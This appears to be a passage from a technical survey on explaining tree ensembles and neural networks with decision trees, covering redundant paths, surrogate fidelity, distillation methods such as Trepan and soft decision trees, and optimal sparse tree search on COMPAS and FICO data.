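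On one 40-test path in an ITI tree for thyroid disease, five or six features were enough to guarantee the prediction. However, ITI often tests the same feature several times on a path, so those 40 tests involved fewer than 40 features.

Searching for the best small tree doesn't eliminate redundant paths. In four published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that look for optimal sparse trees, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. One path in a tic-tac-toe tree tests five squares, although an x in both the top-right and bottom-right corners guarantees the tree's prediction. All 24 example trees that Izza and colleagues list from textbooks and other publications have at least one redundant path. One of these, from the first chapter of the book that introduced CART, has four paths, two of which are redundant.

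Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. But a path with redundant conditions is still a true rule, because every input that meets its conditions gets the stated prediction. It misleads only readers who think every condition is necessary, and a program can remove the redundant ones.

### Removing unnecessary tests

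To shorten a path, the program goes through its features one at a time. It temporarily lets a feature take any value and follows every branch that the remaining conditions allow. If it can reach a leaf with a different class, it restores the feature. Otherwise, it drops the feature.

The toy path ends in B because x is at least 5. The program drops y from the path because letting y vary leads only to leaves labelled B. It keeps x because letting x vary can lead to A. Removing all redundancy from an IAI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, while growing the tree took 70 seconds.

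The minimal explanation the program finds can depend on the order in which it tries the features. Izza and colleagues found 39 different minimal explanations for one path in an insurance tree, so a feature missing from one explanation may appear in another. Finding the explanation with the fewest features is NP-hard even for a single tree.

A reader who wants to know how to change a prediction needs a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features that could alter the prediction if their values changed. In the toy example with x = 4 and y = 1, either lowering x to 2 or raising y to 4 would change the prediction from B to A. But if a patient has two of the ten warning signs, removing one would not cancel the referral. The tree's path ends at the first sign found, so a reader could wrongly think that treating that sign would cancel it. A program can quickly find all contrastive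 explanations by comparing the path with those that lead to other classes.

All these guarantees apply to the tree, so they hold for the ensemble only if the tree matches it exactly. For example, under the one-split surrogate "A if x is below 3, otherwise B", the condition "x at least 3" guarantees that the tree predicts B, but the forest predicts A when x = 4 and y = 5.

### Explaining the ensemble without a tree

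An abductive explanation for a particular input depends only on which prediction the model gives each input. The five exact toy trees and the forest therefore have the same abductive explanations. In principle, a program could compute them directly from the forest without building an equivalent tree.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies when that is feasible. In the table, "fast" means that the computation takes at most polynomial time in the size of the model, and "hard" means that no known method achieves this in every case. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to a prediction over all possible orders of revealing the features. Here, the features are assumed to be independent.

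| Question about a prediction | One tree | Any number of trees | Fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these feature values guarantee it? | Fast | Hard | Fast |
| Which minimal set guarantees it? | Fast | Hard | Fast |
| Which set with the fewest features guarantees it? | Hard | Harder still | Hard |
| What is the smallest number of features that could change it? | Fast | Hard | Fast |
| How often does it hold if only these values stay fixed? | Fast | Hard | Fast |
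| What is a feature's Shapley value? | Fast | Hard | Fast |

Making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty. The forest that Vidal and colleagues built from a 3-SAT formula is hard to analyse even though none of its trees has more than eight leaves.

Using fewer trees makes explanations easier to compute. A program can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree, and k trees with m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations. Three trees with 40 leaves each have up to 64,000 combinations, while 30 trees with four leaves each have up to about 10¹⁸, although both ensembles have 120 leaves. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

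That advice is of little use for an existing forest of 500 trees, although logic solvers may still answer questions about a particular forest quickly. In this work, "interpretable" means only that a computer can produce an explanation efficiently. By that standard, a single tree with a million leaves is more interpretable than an ensemble of 30 tiny trees.

### How people read trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested people on animal-classification trees with 3 to 11 leaves. They chose animals so that unfamiliar subject matter would not affect the results. Sixty-nine people did the first task, and 52 of them completed all 98 questions: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and seven other IT specialists.

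| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Say which features must change, must stay the same or don't matter for the animal to get another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as a bird that doesn't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

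Following a path was easy, but working out how to reach a different class was harder, even in these small trees. It also took longer, partly because it required more clicks. Experts answered 96% of those questions correctly and students 83%. The gap was wider on questions about unusual properties, where experts answered 89% correctly and students 64%.

How far down the tree people had to look for an answer mattered most. In the classification task, looking further down significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16, though it didn't affect accuracy. More leaves also slowed people down, but mainly on nontrivial questions. The depth of the whole tree had little effect of its own. Piltaver and colleagues therefore suggest putting the most common cases near the top, even if rare ones then need longer paths. By this measure, the third toy tree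 is better than the shallowest one.

When people rated the difficulty of whole trees, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, compared with 0.57 for depth. But no tree had more than 11 leaves, so we can't tell from these results how people would cope with the exact trees of several hundred leaves that some small forests require. Negated statements, such as "does not breathe", also slowed people down and led to more mistakes, and they had a larger effect than extra leaves or depth.

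A decision table, which lists combinations of conditions and their outcomes, can be easier to use than a tree. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees and two kinds of rules. As Piltaver and colleagues describe the study, business students with no experience of these formats classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. The students were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and preferred them. These results may not apply to people who use trees every day.

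Later studies also found that a reader's background matters. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people recruited online predicted the actions of a software agent from a tree, a program or a written description. Overall, people predicted better with trees than with text, but those with little computer science experience did better with text. In the smaller user study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants rated trees as more usable and easier to interpret than a neural network, but that comparison is a weak test of whether people read trees correctly.

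Some lay participants in the study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, had trouble even with a tree of two features and two layers. One participant, shown a tree that predicted house prices, wanted the path for their own house highlighted. Highlighting the full path would also draw attention to any redundant tests on it. A program could instead highlight only the features in an abductive explanation, but none of these studies tested whether that would reduce mistakes.

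## Approximating neural networks and other models with trees

Researchers designed most of the methods described so far to explain random forests and boosted trees. Whether a method can also explain other kinds of models with a single tree depends on what it requires from the model.

Forest-based trees, artificial representative trees and joined trees take their splits from the ensemble's own trees, so they cannot be applied to neural networks, which have no splits.

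Vidal and colleagues' search uses only a list of cells and the prediction in each one, so it is guaranteed to find an exact tree for any model whose prediction is constant inside each of a finite number of known boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A list of rules such as "if x is below 3, predict A" qualifies. So does a neural network whose inputs are all yes/no answers, because each combination of answers is a cell. With 15 inputs, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 queries reveal every prediction the network can make. But a network that classifies DNA sequences of 57 letters has 4⁵⁷, or about 2 × 10³⁴, possible inputs, which is far too many to query.

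A tree can be fitted to a model's predictions even if the model has no splits or cells. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, gives a short Python example that fits a tree of depth 3 to a neural network's predictions. For another kind of model, only the lines that create and train the network would change. Vidal and Ferry point out that programs that search for the best tree of a given size could also fit such a tree, using the model's predictions in place of the true outcomes.

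### A boundary that single-feature splits cannot match

A tree fitted in this way may have to be very large to match the original model closely. Suppose a model classifies points in the unit square as A if y exceeds x and as B otherwise. The boundary is a diagonal line, but a tree with single-feature splits can have only horizontal and vertical boundaries, so it needs many splits to approximate the diagonal closely.

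The tree can approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Cut x into k strips of equal width, and in each strip predict A above the height at which the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The tree is then wrong in two small triangles per strip. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2k), so its area is 1/(8k²), and the total area of disagreement is

k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

The tree has two leaves per strip, or 2k in all. It therefore takes 50 leaves to reduce the disagreement to 1% and 500 to reduce it to 0.1%.

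No finite number of leaves is enough for an exact match. The diagonal contains infinitely many points, so some leaf must contain two of them, say (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.51). Because a leaf covers a box, it also contains (0.50, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.50). The first belongs to class A and the second to class B, so the leaf misclassifies one of them.

More features make the problem worse. For the rule "A if z exceeds the average of x and y", the same construction uses k² square columns and 2k² leaves, and its disagreement with the rule is 1/(6k). Reducing the disagreement to 1% takes 578 leaves, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 55,778.

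In *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg describe trees that avoid the staircase by testing weighted sums of features. The single test "y − x is above 0" reproduces the first rule exactly, with two leaves. But a reader has to understand a weighted sum at every split, which is much harder with 13 features than with two.

### Trepan

Craven and Shavlik presented Trepan in the 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* as a way to describe a neural network using queries alone. They noted that it could also work on other opaque models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input according to the most similar training cases.

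Trepan first replaces the labels of the training cases with the network's predictions. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach a node, it generates enough new inputs to make up the difference and labels them with the network too. It draws each feature of a new input separately from a distribution based on the training data, while ensuring that the input satisfies the tests on the path to the node.

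Trepan's tests are more flexible than ordinary splits. An m-of-n test holds when at least m of its n conditions are true, so "2 of {over 50, high cholesterol, smoker}" holds for a patient with any two of the three. Such tests suit neural networks because a neuron typically adds up weighted inputs and responds based on whether the sum is high enough. If the inputs are yes/no answers with equal weights, this is an m-of-n test. These tests can also greatly reduce the number of leaves. The forest of 21 one-split trees described earlier needs 705,432 leaves as an ordinary tree, but a single 11-of-21 test reproduces it. To build a test, Trepan starts with the best single-feature split and adds one condition at a time, keeping m the same or raising it by one.

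Trepan expands the node with the highest value of

share of inputs that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node).

A node that 40% of inputs reach, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach but where agreement is 50% scores 0.05, so Trepan expands it first. Trepan turns a node into a leaf once there is strong evidence that nearly all inputs there have the same class. If 52 inputs at a node all have the same class, the formula in Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the node's inputs share that class. A limit on the number of splits, 15 in the first experiments, keeps the tree readable.

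Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (DNA sequences where the reading of a gene begins), finding DNA regions that code for proteins, and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes. The table compares Trepan's trees with the networks and with trees that C4.5 grew directly from the training data.

| Data set | Cases | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | C4.5 splits | Trepan splits |
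|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems and had fewer splits, although each split could contain several conditions. The protein-coding tree, for example, had ten splits containing 36 conditions in total. Another program that used m-of-n tests but learned from the true labels was also less accurate than Trepan on every problem, so the tests alone don't explain the gain in accuracy.

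The promoter tree predicted the true class more often than it agreed with the network. The two models disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and on about 5.7% the tree was right and the network was wrong. The tree is a decent predictor, but it would give a misleading explanation for roughly one in seven of the network's decisions.

In the thesis, Craven extended the tests to six classification problems, and the trees' fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8%. For one problem, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, the model was a group of 20 networks with about 10,800 parameters in total. Trees with an average of 9.5 splits agreed with it on 89.3% of cases.

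Craven also removed parts of Trepan to see which mattered. With single-feature splits, fidelity was lower on most problems for the same number of splits. Drawing inputs evenly from the whole feature space clearly reduced fidelity on three of the six problems. Using no generated inputs also reduced it on three, but raised it considerably on the telephone data, where many features depend on one another and Trepan's simple generator produced unrealistic combinations. Trepan's order of expansion made almost no difference compared with growing the tree one level at a time, though it gives the user finer control over the tree's size.

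### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, gave up single-feature splits altogether. Each split in a soft decision tree takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability,

probability of going right = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the input, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. If the first split sends an image right with probability 0.9 and the next sends it left with probability 0.8, the image reaches the node below with probability 0.72. The prediction comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. Since the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, a computer can adjust all the splits together in small steps, whereas CART fixes them one at a time.

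Frosst and Hinton trained some of these trees on the true labels alone and others on targets that combined the true labels with a neural network's predicted probabilities. The probabilities contain more information than a label. For example, the network may give an untidy 3 a 10% chance of being an 8.

| Data set | Tree trained on true labels | Tree trained with the network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
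| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Printed letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks) |
| Connect4 positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not given |

Training the tree on the network's predictions closed about half of the accuracy gap between the two models on the digits, but the tree still made four times as many errors. On the letters, it closed only a sixth of the gap. Frosst and Hinton report accuracy rather than fidelity, but their figures for the digits imply that the tree and the network agreed on between 96.0% and 97.5% of test images. The range is narrow because both models are usually right.

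High agreement doesn't make the tree easy to read. Each digit here has 784 pixels and the tree has a depth of 8, so a single path involves eight weighted sums with 784 weights each. The weights can be displayed as an image, but the reader then has to judge by eye whether a digit matches the pattern well enough to take the right-hand branch. This works best near the bottom of the tree, where few classes remain. For example, one split separates 3 from 8 based on the ink in the two places that would close the loops of a 3. Higher up, a split has to separate whole groups of digits, and no single shape describes the difference.

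Splits on individual pixels would be shorter but even less informative. "Pixel 400 is dark" has no fixed meaning because shifting the digit slightly changes which part of it falls on that pixel, whereas an age or a cholesterol level means the same thing for every patient. The Connect4 tree is easier to interpret for a similar reason, since each input is a position on the game board. Its first split separates games played mainly at the edges from games played mainly in the centre.

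Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network, which they describe as working in a completely different way. The path an input takes through the tree therefore explains the tree's decision, not the network's.

Splits that can combine features also did better in more recent work. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted surrogates to a network's behaviour near a single input. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers, while neural decision trees, which can split on several features at once, remained much more faithful.

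### Reading a network instead of querying it

A neural network has no splits, but a program can still read its structure. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) uses a network's weights to build a tree that gives exactly the same outputs. The method, RENTT, applies to networks made of piecewise linear units, most commonly ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive, in which case the neuron is "on", and zero otherwise. For any fixed set of "on" neurons, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The tree therefore has one level for each hidden neuron, which tests whether that neuron is on, and each leaf contains the linear equation for one on/off pattern.

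A network with five hidden neurons has up to 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and one with 30 has up to about a billion. RENTT avoids this growth by building only the branches that the training data reach. Extrapolating from their experiments, Monke and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes to convert, though it could need up to 630 gigabytes of memory. The shortened tree matches the network on every input whose pattern occurred in the training data. The program has to add a branch for each new pattern.

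These trees can be exact because their tests use weighted sums of the original features, so the boundaries can run in any direction. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that this also makes the trees hard to interpret, and they use the trees mainly to calculate how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

Other methods use a network's internals to find an ordinary tree. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) train a second network that takes the first one's weights as input and outputs a tree. The second network learns from many networks trained on artificial data, so it needs no queries or records for a new network. Marton and colleagues illustrate why this could help, using a network that predicts credit card defaults. A tree fitted to randomly generated queries predicted "no default" whenever last month's payment exceeded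 373,000, regardless of the client's payment history. That tree had low fidelity on the real records, but an outsider without those records couldn't have discovered this.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that access to a network's internal activity can also save computing time. Its algorithm extracts a tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries. The proof assumes that the network's internal activity represents the paths of a suitable tree, which may not be true of a given network.

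### Trees distilled from learned controllers

A small difference in agreement can lead to a large difference in reward, as with the cart-pole controller described earlier, but other disagreements are almost harmless. Craven applied Trepan to a network that decided whether lifts in a simulated ten-storey building should stop or continue. A tree with four splits agreed with the network in 89.4% to 91.9% of situations, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally, so they probably had little effect on performance.

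Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, describe how VIPER, an algorithm from 2018, takes the cost of each disagreement into account. It collects situations that arise when the tree is in control, and measures each error by

value of the best action − value of the tree's action,

according to the original controller. Choosing an action worth 99 instead of 100 costs 1, while choosing one worth 20 costs 80. The tree therefore has a strong reason to use its limited number of splits on the second kind of situation.

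Another way to keep a tree small is to add a feature that combines existing ones. Al-Tamari and Kadour did this in a student project on a controller that balances a pole, combining the pole's angle with its speed of rotation. A split on the new feature draws a diagonal boundary in terms of the original two, just as one split on y − x would solve the earlier example. Their tree of depth 7 kept the pole up in all 50 test runs, but it switched abruptly between forces because each leaf holds a single value. The results should be read with caution because the paper reports swings of about 0.5 radians, although a run should fail at 0.21.

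*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the value of such features. In the study, neural networks steer simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. Farooq and Iqbal used CART to fit a tree to 100,000 recorded decisions for each of five drones. With the raw observations, the trees agreed with the networks on 78.2% of new decisions. Adding spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement to 89.4%. Features based on messages raised it to 94.7%, and features describing task progress raised it to 97.9%.

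Those trees had a depth of 15 and about 1,801 leaves each. At depth 10, fidelity was 91.2%. Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 raised fidelity by 0.4 percentage points, to 98.3%, but more than doubled the number of leaves, to about 4,201. No one could read a whole tree of either size, and Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract parts with 8 to 15 nodes that lead to dangerous situations.

They use the complete trees for automatic checking. A program estimated from the trees that the drones had a 0.3% chance of colliding during a run, compared with 0.2% when the original networks controlled them in simulation. The chance of capturing all three targets differed more, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. Farooq and Iqbal also derive a limit on how much worse the networks could be than the trees,

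network's risk ≤ tree's risk + number of steps × rate of disagreement.

With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, this gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit guarantees nothing. The evidence that the trees' safety results apply to the networks therefore comes from the simulations.

Some recent work aims for trees that people can read in full. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) distils a heating controller into trees with 3 to 31 splits. With enough splits, trees that could grow deeper on one side came closer to the original controller's performance than balanced trees with the same number of splits. Craven had found no such benefit in classification. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) fits a tree to a network's recorded actions,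 then prunes it step by step, so a reader can see how its structure changes.

### How much of the claim holds

The claim is correct for methods that take their splits from an ensemble. TreeSHAP, which attributes a prediction to features instead of building a tree, is also fast because it uses tree structure. Monke and colleagues note that the general calculation is intractable in many common settings.

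A tree with single-feature splits can match a model exactly only if the model's input space divides into a finite number of boxes, each with a constant prediction. Tree ensembles always meet this condition, and some other models do too. A neural network with continuous inputs generally needs a tree that splits on weighted sums of features instead. Trees can also be fitted to the queried predictions of models other than tree ensembles, as Trepan showed with neural networks in 1996.

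Even when only the forest has an exactly equivalent tree, this may matter little to a reader. Suppose a forest and a neural network have both learned the diagonal rule, and the forest's boundary is a staircase with 250 steps. The forest's exact tree needs hundreds of leaves, but a tree with 50 leaves would disagree with either model on only about 1% of the square.

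## Training a small tree directly instead of explaining a forest

The methods so far start from an existing model and look for a tree that resembles it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a model's decisions seriously affect people, developers should instead train a model that people can read, such as a small tree or a short list of rules.

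### Rudin's argument

According to Rudin, explanations "must be wrong", because a surrogate that always agreed with the original model could replace it. A surrogate that agrees 90% of the time gives wrong explanations for the other 10% of cases. If nobody knows which explanations are wrong, people can't trust any of them, or the model they are supposed to explain.

A surrogate that nearly always agrees with the original model may still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a linear model that depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can approximate a score that doesn't. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

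The exact trees in earlier sections partly support the argument. The 12-leaf tree for the pulsar data could replace its forest, but even the smallest exact tree for the breast cancer data was harder to read than the forest. An abductive explanation of a single prediction can also be exactly correct without replacing the model. The argument is therefore strongest against readable surrogates for a whole model.

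### Reasons to keep explaining the forest

One reason to explain the forest anyway is that it may already be in use. If a lender has rejected applicants with a forest, a new tree trained on the repayment records can't show why. Even Suknaic's best FICO tree of depth 6, built to imitate the forest, disagreed with it on about one training case in eight. A directly trained tree may happen to be faithful to the forest, as the reference tree was in one of Mairhöfer and colleagues' simulations, but nothing in its training ensures this. An auditor therefore has to study the forest itself. The ProPublica case shows the danger of relying on the surrogate alone. Bastani and colleagues, by contrast, checked the surprising branch of their diabetes tree against both the forest and the data.

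Another reply is that a forest's predictions can be better training labels than noisy outcomes. Arzamasov and colleagues' results support this for small samples, since their retrained trees were usually more accurate than trees of the same maximum size grown on the original data. Liu and colleagues also found that rules extracted from ensembles predicted better than interpretable tree-based models built directly from the data. But this is a reason to use a forest to train a tree. If that tree then makes the decisions, people can read the model that affects them, which is what Rudin wants.

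Finally, a partial summary can be useful if its errors are reported. Rudin's proposed change of name allows for this, but a single fidelity figure is not enough. The one-split surrogate for the three-tree forest has a fidelity of 87.5% overall. It always agrees with the forest in the leaf where x is below 3, and 80% of the time in the other leaf. Reporting fidelity for each leaf would show readers where to be careful. Readers can also run both models on a particular person and discard the explanation if the predictions differ.

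The surrogate's reason can be incomplete even when its prediction matches the forest's. At x = 4 and y = 1, both models predict B, but the surrogate's reason leaves out y, which also affects the forest's prediction there.

### Proving that no better tree exists

Rudin's alternative requires small trees that are accurate. A greedy algorithm such as CART can miss them, so other algorithms search for the tree with the lowest

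score = error rate on the training data + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is the penalty per leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Suppose the training data are spread evenly over the toy rectangle and the true classes match the three-tree forest's predictions. A single leaf is wrong half the time and scores 0.51. The split at x = 3 is wrong 12.5% of the time and scores 0.145, while an exact tree with four leaves scores 0.04. No tree with three leaves makes fewer errors than the best tree with two, so an algorithm that added one leaf at a time, and kept it only if the score improved, would stop at two leaves. If λ were above 0.0625, two leaves would be the right choice, because the penalty for two more leaves would exceed the reduction in error.

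*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes branch and bound, which an algorithm can use to prove that 0.04 is the lowest possible score. For each region, the algorithm keeps a lower bound on the score of any subtree for that region. A region with only one class needs one leaf, which adds 0.01. In this example, a region with both classes adds at least 0.02, because it either needs a second leaf or stays a single leaf that makes many errors.

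- After a first split at y = 3, both sides contain both classes, so the total is at least 0.04.
- After a first split at x = 3, the left side adds 0.01 and the right side at least 0.02. That allows a total of 0.03, so the algorithm has to look further. However it splits the right side, one part still contains both classes, which raises the total to at least 0.04.
- A first split at x = 5 gives the same result.

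No first split can lead to a better score, so the four-leaf tree is optimal.

On larger problems, the bounds let the algorithm skip most of the search. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.24, and the lower bounds for the two sides of another first split are 0.15 and 0.10. Every tree that starts with that split scores at least 0.25, so the algorithm can ignore them all. These savings are essential because there are so many possible trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth 4 for only 20 features.

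The proof applies only to the training data, the permitted splits and the chosen penalty, so another tree may predict better on new cases. Still, according to studies that Babbar and colleagues cite, optimal trees are on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and up to 10 points more accurate on some data sets.

### Using an ensemble to guide the search

Branch and bound can still take too long when features have many possible split values. The FICO data, for example, have only 23 features but allow 1,917 yes/no tests. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) reduce the work by first training a boosted ensemble and using it to make guesses.

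The method first uses the ensemble to narrow down the split values. It collects every split value in the ensemble, then repeatedly removes the least important one and retrains the ensemble on the rest until accuracy on the training data falls. The tree search then considers only the remaining values.

The ensemble also provides tighter lower bounds. Suppose a group contains 1,000 of 10,000 training cases, the ensemble misclassifies 250 of them, and the penalty is 0.001 per leaf. The method uses 0.025 + 0.001 = 0.026 as a guessed lower bound on the score of any subtree for this group. An ordinary search might start with a bound of 0.002, which rules out very little. With the guessed bound, the algorithm can discard other splits much earlier, and it stops working on the group once it finds a subtree that scores 0.026 or less.

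These guesses weaken the proof of optimality, since the ensemble may make errors that a small tree could avoid. McTavish and colleagues prove that, for the same set of split values, a tree found with guessed bounds has a score that exceeds the best possible score by at most the share of training cases that the ensemble gets wrong and the optimal tree gets right. If there are 100 such cases among 10,000, the score is at most 0.01 too high. A poor ensemble can therefore lead to a worse tree, as an ensemble with about 75% accuracy did, compared with a stronger one, on an artificial data set of two interlocking spirals.

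A surrogate has to reproduce the ensemble's predictions, but the tree here is scored on the true outcomes, so its predictions can differ from the ensemble's wherever that improves its score. The ensemble only helps to find the tree and isn't needed afterwards.

### Small trees for COMPAS and FICO

McTavish and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,907 defendants, and on 10,459 FICO loan records. The COMPAS task is to predict arrest within two years from seven features, such as age and number of prior offences. The FICO task is to predict whether a borrower will default. The table shows individual trees from their paper.

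| Data set | Penalty per leaf | Depth limit | Leaves | Test accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.005 | 3 | 5 | 68.7% | 0.4 |
| COMPAS | 0.001 | 3 | 7 | 68.9% | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 0.001 | 5 | 9 | 69.6% | 34.8 |
| FICO | 0.001 | 3 | 6 | 71.1% | 0.2 |
| FICO | 0.001 | 5 | 7 | 71.9% | 8.1 |
| FICO | 0.0005 | 5 | 10 | 71.7% | 10.8 |

Each tree was tested on one fifth of the data, so its accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the differences within each data set could be due to chance. Averaged over all five test sets, trees with a depth limit of 5 and the lower of the two penalties were 68.1% accurate on COMPAS and 71.2% on FICO. When run without guesses, GOSDT (the program that McTavish and colleagues had modified) reached the 30-minute time limit on COMPAS, and its best tree by then was 65.7% accurate. On FICO it ran out of memory and returned no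 tree.

The small trees' test accuracy was close to that of 100 boosted trees of depth 3, and sometimes higher. Together, those 100 trees can have up to 800 leaves. Vidal and colleagues' pruned exact trees had 11 to 12 leaves on these data sets and were slightly less accurate, but they came from forests of only ten small trees.

Rudin also reports that three rules based on age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS score on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS isn't a machine-learning ensemble, though, so the result doesn't show that simple rules can match one. The FICO data come from a 2018 competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin says interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes. The one that won the FICO Recognition Prize was an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each feature,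 so interpretable models other than trees can also compete.

Since 2025, researchers have made the search faster without relying on an ensemble. Babbar and colleagues found that greedy splits do most harm near the root and little near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches the top levels exhaustively, assuming greedy splits below them, then replaces the greedy subtrees with optimal ones. With a depth limit of 5, it searches the top two levels this way. That is enough for Deng's two-player problem, where neither player looks useful as a first split but the two together determine the result. On Washington bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. SPLIT's trees are usually close to optimal, but unlike GOSDT, it does not prove that no better tree exists.

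### Why an accurate small tree may exist

The Rashomon set is the collection of models whose performance is close to the best. For trees, one can define it as all trees within a chosen depth whose score is at most

lowest possible score + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. The name refers to a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The near-optimal trees counted in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* are Rashomon sets, including the 12,785 trees for COMPAS.

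Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains an interpretable model. Suppose every complicated model has a ten-leaf tree that agrees with it on at least 90% of cases. That tree could be up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the model. But suppose also that, for one complicated model, the Rashomon set contains every model that agrees with it on at least 90% of cases. The set must then contain that model's ten-leaf tree. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a general form of this argument, which needs only weak assumptions.

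When outcomes are hard to predict, two models can disagree often and still be about equally accurate, as Suknaic's FICO tree and forest were. This disagreement is a problem only if the tree is meant to explain the forest rather than replace it.

Measuring a Rashomon set directly takes a lot of computation, so *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests running several standard methods first. In its experiments, when the set was large, most methods performed similarly and accurate simple models existed. Similar performance is a reason to look for a small tree, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate one exists, because the methods may share a weakness or the simple model may be additive rather than a tree.

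The number of trees in the set is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the penalty, the tolerance and the permitted splits. With different settings, Babbar and colleagues found only 27 trees for COMPAS. Researchers therefore also consider the Rashomon ratio, the share of all possible models that are in the set. Even a large set can be such a tiny share that picking trees at random would almost never find one of its members. Heile and colleagues cite examples of around 10⁻³⁷ per cent with a tolerance of five percentage points.

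Heile and colleagues designed PRAXIS to list most of the set quickly. For each possible split, it uses a fast method to build a good tree on each side, and drops the split if the two trees together exceed the permitted score. This can discard a few valid trees, but in their experiments PRAXIS usually recovered almost the whole set and was orders of magnitude faster than exact methods. A user can then search the list for a tree that avoids a certain feature or treats groups more equally.

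A large set of equally accurate trees also makes any one tree less informative about the world, and it causes the instability that Breiman described. A directly trained tree explains its own decisions exactly, but another tree could predict equally well with different features. Finding out which features matter requires examining many trees in the set.

### Where ensembles keep a clear lead

Vidal and Ferry conclude that single trees, even optimal ones, are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks. One such task is predicting an outcome that depends on many small effects. A tree with ten leaves has nine splits, so it can use at most nine features, whereas an ensemble can add up contributions from hundreds. The household income survey had about 15,000 features, and the boosted ensemble explained about twice as much of the variance as the four-leaf tree. That tree was very small, so the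 gap overstates the ensemble's advantage over single trees in general. The ten extracted rules performed nearly as well as the ensemble, but finding them required training the ensemble first.

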